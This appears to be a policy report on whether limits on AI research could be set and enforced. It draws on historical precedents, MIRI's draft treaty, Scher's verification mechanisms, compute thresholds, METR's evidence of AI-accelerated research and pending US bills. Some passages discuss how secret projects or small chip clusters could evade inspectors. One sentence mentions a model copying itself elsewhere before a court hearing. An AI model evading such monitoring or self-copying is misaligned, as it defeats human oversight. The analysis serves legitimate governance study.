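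It also changed what companies worked on. The more of a company's applications the office had sealed in a field, the more likely it was to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without a government contract. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Customers also lost out for a time. The chemical company DuPont listed almost none of the new terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, though the difference had disappeared by 1949.

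To find out whether the secrecy worked, Gross tracked how often new technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in Google's scanned books. Their use jumped only after the orders ended in 1945. This is good evidence that the public had not known about the inventions, but it cannot show what foreign spies knew. Gross left out the patents from the wartime atomic bomb project, whose most important secret had already reached Moscow.

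### Mice under licence

In the 1990s, DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. "Onco" mice are prone to cancer, and "Cre-lox" mice let a researcher switch off a gene in one part of the body. Academics who wanted to use them faced strict conditions, including claims by DuPont on whatever they discovered. NIH then negotiated agreements under which academics could use the mice for free and DuPont dropped those claims.

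*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 of these mice with about 2,000 others that the agreements did not affect. It counted citations to the paper that first described each mouse, because scientists who use a mouse normally cite that paper. After access opened, annual citations rose by 30% relative to those for the other mice. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

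Most of the new work came from newcomers. Citations from senior scientists who had not used a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The research also became more varied. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that papers usually attract fewer new keywords as they age, but papers on the DuPont mice attracted a second wave once access improved. The published version of the study (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) adds that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, contrary to what defenders of strong patents might have feared.

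DuPont's conditions protected its income, not safety, so the study cannot show whether restrictions prevent harm. It is more useful as a warning about managed access. An AI company that attaches similar conditions to a model will hear complaints from its existing users but not from people who never applied. According to these results, those people could be the ones with the most original ideas.

### What the record leaves out

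The research lost to a restriction is easier to measure than the harm it prevented. Economists can count the papers that stopped appearing, but it is hard to tell whether a restriction prevented a disaster or none was going to happen. For example, 50 years of recombinant DNA research without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against a large danger than against a small one. If the work had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through 50 years safely would still have been 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Many people take the safe record as a sign that the worries of 1974 were foolish, but researchers also did the most worrying experiments under precautions or not at all.

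Successful secrecy also leaves little evidence. Gross could study the wartime patents only because the government had released them. If a physicist in 1950 had a dangerous idea and died without telling anyone, historians have no way to count that secrecy as a success. Technologies that people chose not to build are similarly easy to overlook. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than any ever tested, and few people have heard of it because nobody built it.

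The bias can also make a restriction look more successful than it was. Without Pasechnik's defection, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for much longer. Other restrictions with no known violations may also have been violated in secret.

### When restrictions held

The restrictions that lasted had one or more of four advantages: few people could do the work, the materials were scarce, outsiders could recognise the result, or the researchers agreed to stop. The table gives a rough judgement for each case and for two parts of AI research, training the largest models and finding better methods.

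| Research | Few people able to do it? | Scarce materials? | Recognisable result? | Researchers agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | At first | Yes | Yes, once tested | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Soviet germ weapons | No | No | No | No |
| Airborne H5N1 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in ferrets | For about a year |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
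| Training the largest AI models | A few companies | Yes, chips | Partly | No |
| Finding better AI methods | No | No | Rarely | No |

Restrictions seem to have worked best over the long run when the necessary materials were scarce. Bomb designs leaked within a few years, but plutonium is still hard to make. The voluntary pauses in biology lasted from months to a couple of years, which was long enough to write safety rules. Their organisers had not asked for much longer, so these pauses don't show whether scientists would have stopped for decades, as MIRI's agreement might require.

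Training the largest AI models meets the condition of scarce materials fairly well, since it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but research on methods does not. The university group's first trial needs only 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the number that MIRI would let people keep without monitoring, could do that in about two days at typical efficiency. The discovery of a cheaper training method would also be harder to recognise from outside than a bomb test, which shakes the ground, because its only outward sign would be a smaller electricity bill for the laboratory.

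More people have always been able to do AI research than could engineer flu viruses in 2012, and AI systems now do some of the work. Cryptography is a closer parallel than flu research because it also needed only ordinary computers and skills that many people had. The American export controls described earlier could not stop strong encryption from spreading.

Agreement among researchers is the condition people could most easily change. In 1974 and in 2012, the scientists who called for a pause included those best able to break it, and none of them was giving up a product already on sale; Genentech was not founded until 1976. By contrast, the leading AI companies already earn billions of dollars from the models their research improves, and prominent scientists such as LeCun and Ng oppose a pause. Anthropic has delayed its next model, but other companies are not obliged to do the same.

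## Whether limits on AI research could be enforced

A law requiring every company to hold back would achieve little if nobody could tell who was breaking it. Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement would therefore require each member country to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers working close to the forbidden areas, explains the limits to them and punishes those who cross them. It would also let the United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations.

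A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and the threat of punishment might not be enough to keep them from joining secret projects. A good salary in other work would give them less reason to join. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

Article IX leaves most of the practical detail for later. Aaron Scher's solo paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it harder. Scher considers three possible offenders: a government running a secret project, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and a small group of academics acting out of conviction.

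### What inspectors could check

Scher sorts the 28 mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers; intelligence gathering | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Organisations known to do similar work | 12 | Software that searches a company's code for forbidden methods; resident auditors | Work outside those organisations goes unseen |
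| Known AI chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods; scanning the tasks people give to AI models | Inspectors must find the chips first |
| The spread of knowledge and tools | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of AI that can do research | Company security would probably fail against a determined government |

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects. Governments already have experience with both. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that forbids them to speak.

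For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and report only that one program contains a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors any trade secrets. That might avoid disputes like the one between Anthropic and the House of Commons committee. But inspectors would have to make sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

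Scher also sees value in reviewing training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This check would stop the university group's large run and make it harder for a government to use the results of secret research in its large, declared data centres.

Some of the other mechanisms are much weaker. A company could have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. This would be cheap but would not stop a competent cheat. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Many of the chip-based checks do not work well enough yet. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices for chips will take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would have to be on site.

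### Eight chips or a thousand

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A site with 100,000 H100 chips is easy to find because of its size and electricity demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 would be really difficult to find. Yet their agreement would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 chips. They chose 16 partly because that many chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, even under favourable assumptions, and partly because very few hobbyists own that many. They add that the limit might have to drop to eight.

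Finding a better method can take far less computing than training a leading model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each took. About half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and about half needed fewer total operations than training GPT-2, or around 10²¹ FLOP. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at half its top speed could do in about a day.

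So researchers could have developed half of these innovations on clusters half the size of those the agreement would leave unmonitored. Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely, on their own, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the larger tests that other teams run later, so the innovations took more computing than estimated. Barnett's list also excludes the secret methods of closed companies and improvements made after pretraining. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

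Innovations are also using more computation. Among those that needed a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. The finding that half needed fewer than eight H100s therefore partly reflects older ideas, from when everyone had less hardware. A cap would affect more of the newer ones, if they really need so many chips and their inventors weren't just using what they had.

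There is better evidence that researchers need many chips to find out whether an idea is worth using. People in the industry report that many methods that succeed in small experiments disappoint in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a measure of the difference. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements the paper tested or found in the literature explained less than a 100-fold gain in small models. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold saving over the older LSTM design, rather than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Researchers limited to small experiments could collect many promising methods without knowing which would help a large model or whether they would work together.

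However, a small laboratory may discover a method that is useful only at large scale. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model, but its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to stop people from exploiting such a discovery than from making it. Secret methods could accumulate, and if the agreement collapsed after ten years, whoever had them could quickly scale them up.

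### How many people to watch

Inspectors could watch researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues give rough sizes for the groups that might matter. The smallest is the few people critical to the most advanced work, and the largest is everyone with some technical knowledge of AI. The last column shows how many pairs of inspectors it would take to interview everyone in each group once a year, assuming each pair can interview two people a day, 200 days a year.

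| Group | Approximate size | Pairs of inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 13 |
| People who attend leading AI conferences | 70,000 | 175 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 2,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million, perhaps several times more | 25,000 or more |

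Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter. A few hundred inspectors, a small staff compared with a tax office's, could interview them all. But interviews would miss a newcomer with an unusual idea. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on an entirely different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

The threat of prison would deter some people from doing banned research, leaving less for inspectors to detect. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure "speculative" and says it depends on whether people expect the law to be enforced. The guess is plausible for companies, which would struggle to persuade investors to fund illegal work, but less so for a government's own secret project, because the people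 running it would not expect their government to prosecute them.

Secret projects also risk exposure by their own staff. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 200 would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of ten would have about a 10% chance. Each person's chance of reporting may be far lower in a police state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests.

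### When AI does the research

Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that automation would weaken any limits on human researchers. A secret project could manage with fewer people, so there would be fewer to interview and fewer who might report it.

The best public evidence of how close this is is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing the company's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

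The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

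A doubling of overall progress implies that AI is helping individual researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimates the effect in three steps:

- Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
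- Finding methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done.
- The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the figure up to around tenfold.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12-fold.

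If the tenfold figure is right, Scher's guess about the effect of criminal penalties looks less reassuring. Cutting research effort to a tenth of its present level would only return it to where it was before AI began to help, when algorithms were already improving quickly. Chips would still matter, though. Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × chips). On that assumption, lawbreakers with as much labour as the whole field had before AI helped, but only 1% of the chips it used for experiments, would find new methods at √(1 × 0.01), or a tenth, of the old pace. They would also need chips to run the AI helping them.

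Automation therefore makes it more useful to monitor chips and less useful to monitor people. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. But AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on home computers.

The draft agreement is already out of date on this point. It would let people keep using existing models, which, Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025, did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's internal models now can. If governments signed the agreement today, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked the most capable models to do, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Monitoring use is harder than monitoring training because a model needs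 far fewer chips to run than to train.

METR's study was also a small trial of inspection under unusually favourable conditions. Anthropic invited the researchers in and shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant. Inspectors under a treaty would face a different question, whether anyone was doing forbidden research, but some of their hosts would be trying to mislead them.

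### What enforcement would cost

Several of Scher's mechanisms would change scientists' working lives. High-risk researchers might have to use work computers that send data to inspectors, register their plans in advance, submit results before publication, or work in secure rooms without their phones. These measures have precedents. Many companies monitor their employees' computers, and American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. But inspectors of AI research would be reading what people wrote to their colleagues about their ideas, rather than watching a reactor.

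Most of the people flagged by screening would be innocent. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 people who attend leading AI conferences were breaking the law, and that screening caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It would flag about 3,560 people, only 63 of them guilty. Scher suggests using weak evidence such as lie-detector results only to prompt further investigation, but that would still mean investigating about 3,500 people who had done nothing wrong.

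Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A ministry with access to researchers' messages would learn which of them criticised the government. If the evidence was secret, an accusation of forbidden research would be hard to disprove in public. Whistleblower channels pose little of this risk because they do not involve surveillance.

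Scher and colleagues reply that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Those precedents show that a democracy can have such powers, but they don't show that it will use them well. One of the agreement's safeguards would let a researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That might protect an American from Chinese interviewers, but it would not protect a dissident from their own government.

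As a last resort, Article XII of the agreement would allow any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on the hardware. Members would have to explain their actions publicly and, except in an emergency, try sanctions and other milder measures first. But evidence about research is often ambiguous, and a government that misread it could start a war over a legal experiment.

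### Stopping alone or together

Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to need about six months to catch up, so a US ban would gain only that much time even if it were perfectly enforced at home. They think that if the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate.

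Companies face the same difficulty. On 12 September, while METR was studying Anthropic's data, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI, even though his own company was speeding up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

A country that stopped some AI research could try to slow other countries with export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines how well this might work, using DeepSeek-V3 as its case. DeepSeek reported training the model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the model suggests that export controls cannot completely stop a country from improving its AI. Barnett's study of the 36 innovations also supports this conclusion, since rival countries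 probably already have enough hardware to keep finding better methods.

Still, the controls had some effect. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Training even this efficient model on 16 chips would have taken about 20 years. Export controls can therefore slow a rival, but they are much less effective than the rival's agreement to stop.

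Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China, which lead in AI, made a deal, they could together persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. Neither would have to trust the other, because each would keep its own intelligence agencies and receive everything the inspectors found. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. However, inspectors can't count ideas as they counted missiles under START, and either government might refuse to open a classified AI programme to the other.

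The draft agreement's rules on surprise inspections also leave a large gap, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus, and the United States and China would be the council's first two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Under it, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, though no country has ever requested such an inspection. An American or Chinese veto would at least look suspicious, and the other side might respond by leaving the agreement.

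Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today and suggests smaller steps first. The two governments could tell each other where their largest data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Neither would have to stop anything, and each would get some practice checking the other's claims.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on whether the two governments believe a superintelligence could be controlled. If both were convinced that nobody could control one, neither would expect to gain by building it in secret, which is why Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory. But if either government thought its own scientists could control one, it would expect an enormous military and economic advantage from cheating. The other government would then need to be confident that there were no hidden laboratories, and none of the 28 mechanisms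 can establish that.

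## Whether a safety institute should set the limits

Somebody has to decide which research to forbid before inspectors can look for it. Legislatures are slow, and few of their members understand training methods, so one option is to give the decision to the public bodies that already test advanced AI. But governments created most of these bodies to study models and give advice, and would need to pass new laws before the bodies could ban anything.

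### What existing bodies may do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It tests models, advises officials, publishes research and awards grants, but does not list any power to make a company hand over a model or to block a model's release. No act of Parliament created it. At its launch in 2023, the UK government said that companies would share information voluntarily and that the institute would not declare any system safe, since tests might not reveal everything a system could do.

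The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a bill drafted in June 2026 would have established CAISI by statute, and this suggests that it had no statute of its own. An executive order had set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

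Companies may feel pressure to comply even when a request is voluntary. In October, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that wants federal contracts has good reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse. But when the pressure is informal, the company may have no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

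The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers behind it because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. These powers apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts most research done before a model reaches that market.

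None of the three bodies could tell the university group with the tenfold saving to study something else. AISI and CAISI could ask to see the work, and the AI Office would have little authority over the group until it released its model.

### Why an institute might choose well

An institute can use evidence that a legislature may never see. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests related to national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. Politicians also struggle to get evidence about companies, as Liam Byrne found when he asked Anthropic for METR's full report. If an institute had a legal right to such documents, it could judge the danger without publishing the details.

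A safety institute would also have people who understood what they were banning. AISI's leaders include a former Google DeepMind researcher and OpenAI's former head of governance. They might see at once that a technique for reading X-rays faster would work on AI models of every kind, which a minister could easily miss.

An institute could also act faster than a legislature. It could lower a limit on computation every few months to keep up with better training methods, whereas amending a law might take years.

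Researchers might benefit from one office they could ask whether their work is allowed. A cautious researcher may now have to satisfy a university, a funder and a conference, each with its own standard. Under a vague criminal law, a prosecutor could later disagree with all of them. An institute could give her a written answer before she started, and the law could protect her from prosecution if she followed it.

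### Why it might choose badly

AISI depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models, and a company may be less willing to cooperate with a body that can shut down its research. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked instead for compulsory independent audits and binding government standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

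Compulsory inspection would give inspectors access, but it would not necessarily make people speak freely. In the 1970s, American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. A separate board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. Scientists might be similarly reluctant to describe worrying results to an AI institute that could ban their research.

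Drug regulators are a partial counterexample. They both investigate and forbid, and companies give them enormous amounts of data because they cannot sell a drug without approval. The power to refuse works well when a company needs permission and the regulator knows what to ask for, but it is less useful for finding out about an accident that nobody outside the laboratory noticed. A government could keep AISI as the investigator and give another body the power to forbid, but both would then compete for the same few experts.

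Scientific expertise also cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. Two people at AISI might agree on what a training method does but disagree about whether possible medical benefits justify the risk. Voters can remove a minister who makes that choice badly, but not an institute's staff. People would also distrust staff who had worked in industry, particularly if a ban hurt a former employer's rival.

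If officials write the list early, their mistakes could stay in it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He would rather have private verifiers compete and answer for the results. An institute could revise its list often, but it would have a reason to add entries more readily than it removed them, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed and would seldom hear about a discovery it had prevented.

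### Who could say no under the American proposals

By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated a draft. The table compares these four with MIRI's draft agreement, the only one of the five that would ban research topics directly.

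| Proposal | Who examines the work | Who can block it | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations with a federal licence | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Development, internal use or release of a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Release of a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, with further powers for CAISI | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
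| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, without a licence | A court, at the government's request | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MIRI's draft agreement | National agencies and international inspectors | The Research Controls division, through member governments | Lines of research, as well as training runs |

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that its sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised, lets the Secretary, as an emergency measure, stop a company from developing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by the model.

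Suppose the Secretary issues a first order on 1 March. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The first order expires by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it if he or she finds again that the risk is imminent. The company generally cannot go to court until there is a final order, so it could lose about six weeks of work before a judge looks at the case.

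The bill gives this power to a politician, the Secretary, who must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. The under secretary runs the new regulator. This arrangement puts the decision in the hands of someone who answers to an elected president, but it also lets the Secretary overrule the experts, whether to make the limits stricter or looser.

Anthropic's draft would bring in a judge much earlier. The company says it would make developers test their most powerful models, submit to independent evaluation and publish their findings (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). But The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could therefore continue during the case, whereas under FRONTIER it would have to stop first.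 *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against a minister who wants to punish a critic, but it is a poor way to handle a model that might copy itself elsewhere before the hearing.

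Both designs address imminent danger. A government could not use either to stop the university group, because the group's method might contribute to a catastrophe years later and its largest run would be 200 times too small for FRONTIER to cover.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would work more like drug approval, requiring companies to get permission before each release. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

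The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting a safety institute limit research. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, promised civil penalties, emergency powers and rules that adapt as the technology changes in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft would let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what they put into developing a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

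Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, companies would by then need about 1/32 of the computation for the same result (10^1.5 ≈ 32). Even if methods improve only threefold a year, they would need less than a fifth. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model in a crisis but could not set the pace of development.

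CAISI would need enough staff to use any powers the law gave it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a blueprint under which CAISI would have to test models but could not block them. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on one question at one company, which gives some idea of the work involved.

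### Who may change the list

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but would not let them lower it. This would protect small companies from an agency that wanted to expand. But as training came to require fewer operations, equally dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

MIRI's draft agreement goes to the other extreme by letting its Research Controls division change its own categories. Unelected international officials could therefore make a professor's subject illegal.

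The EU lets officials adjust technical thresholds fairly quickly but leaves politicians to decide what to ban. The Commission can change the threshold above which a model faces the strictest duties, currently 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Parliament and the member governments have to amend the law itself to add a banned practice to Article 5, as they did in 2026. Britain has divided decisions about research on human embryos in a similar way since 1990.

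### The 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to study outside the body, and British law barely covered what they could do with them. In 1982, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and only one embryologist, Anne McLaren.

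The Warnock committee recommended in 1984 that embryo research be legal under licence, but only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. An embryo can rarely split into twins after that, so some people see this as the point at which an individual begins. Warnock did not think biology proved that research was acceptable on day 14 and wrong on day 15. She wanted a definite limit, and anyone could count a number of days.

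Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it. In February 1985, the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban all embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time.

That year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary body to inspect laboratories and approve projects along the lines Warnock had proposed. Scientists campaigned hard, arguing that the research would help couples avoid passing on serious diseases. In April 1990, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November.

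In the Act, Parliament banned some things outright, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. These include keeping an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Everything else needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and research without one can lead to two years in prison. The HFEA inspects laboratories and can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it, but it cannot license anything that Parliament has banned.

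To get a research licence, scientists must show that their project is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes listed in law, and that they need to use embryos. The licence lasts three years at most. The chair, the deputy chair and at least half of the other members of the HFEA must neither practise medicine nor work in the field it regulates. Experts still advise on every application but do not control the decision.

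Ministers can add to the list of purposes only if both houses of Parliament agree. The original list mostly covered infertility, miscarriage and inherited conditions. When scientists wanted to use embryonic stem cells to study other serious diseases, the government proposed an addition, and the Commons approved it by 366 to 174 in December 2000.

The HFEA could decide whether to allow new techniques itself, within the limits set by Parliament. In February 2016, it allowed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in human embryos with CRISPR, a method that did not exist in 1990. She had to get approval from an ethics committee before starting, and the law still barred her from growing the embryos beyond 14 days. Parliament did not need to vote because the law already allowed research for the project's purpose.

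The wording of the Act once caused trouble. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg without fertilising it. In November 2001, a High Court judge ruled that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act. Parliament took less than three weeks to ban placing one in a woman. Higher courts later decided that the original Act had covered cloned embryos.

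For 26 years after the Act passed, the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the rule. Scientists know little about the next two weeks of development, when many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin. The HFEA proposed in late 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days.

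Supporters of extending the 14-day limit say that it now blocks useful research. Opponents reply that Parliament accepted embryo research because of a promise to stop at day 14, and that the promise means little if the limit moves as soon as scientists can reach it. Researchers have also made structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos. British law probably does not treat these as embryos, so the limit would not apply to them. The HFEA can point out this gap and recommend a change, but only Parliament can decide how long scientists may keep a human embryo.

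### What AI could borrow

The division of labour would carry over well. A legislature could forbid a few things by name, such as training above a set amount of computation or letting AI run a research programme without human approval, and an authority could license work within those limits. The authority could attach conditions to the university group's largest run without deciding whether research on cheaper training should be allowed. To ban the topic, it would have to ask the legislature.

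The HFEA's rule on membership would be worth copying, since AI experts are even more likely than embryologists to have worked for the companies they would regulate. Its list of approved purposes would be worth copying too, though it would restrict AI research less than it restricts embryo research, because nearly every AI company could say that its next model would help to treat serious diseases.

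The 14-day limit has no good counterpart in AI. An embryo reaches roughly the same stage on day 14 as it did in 1990, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so an AI authority would need some freedom to lower a ceiling between votes. The legislature could keep control by letting each reduction take effect at once and lapse after, say, six months unless members approved it. Scientists accepted Warnock's limit partly because it came before they could do anything it prohibited, whereas the largest AI training runs have already exceeded MIRI's ceiling a hundredfold.

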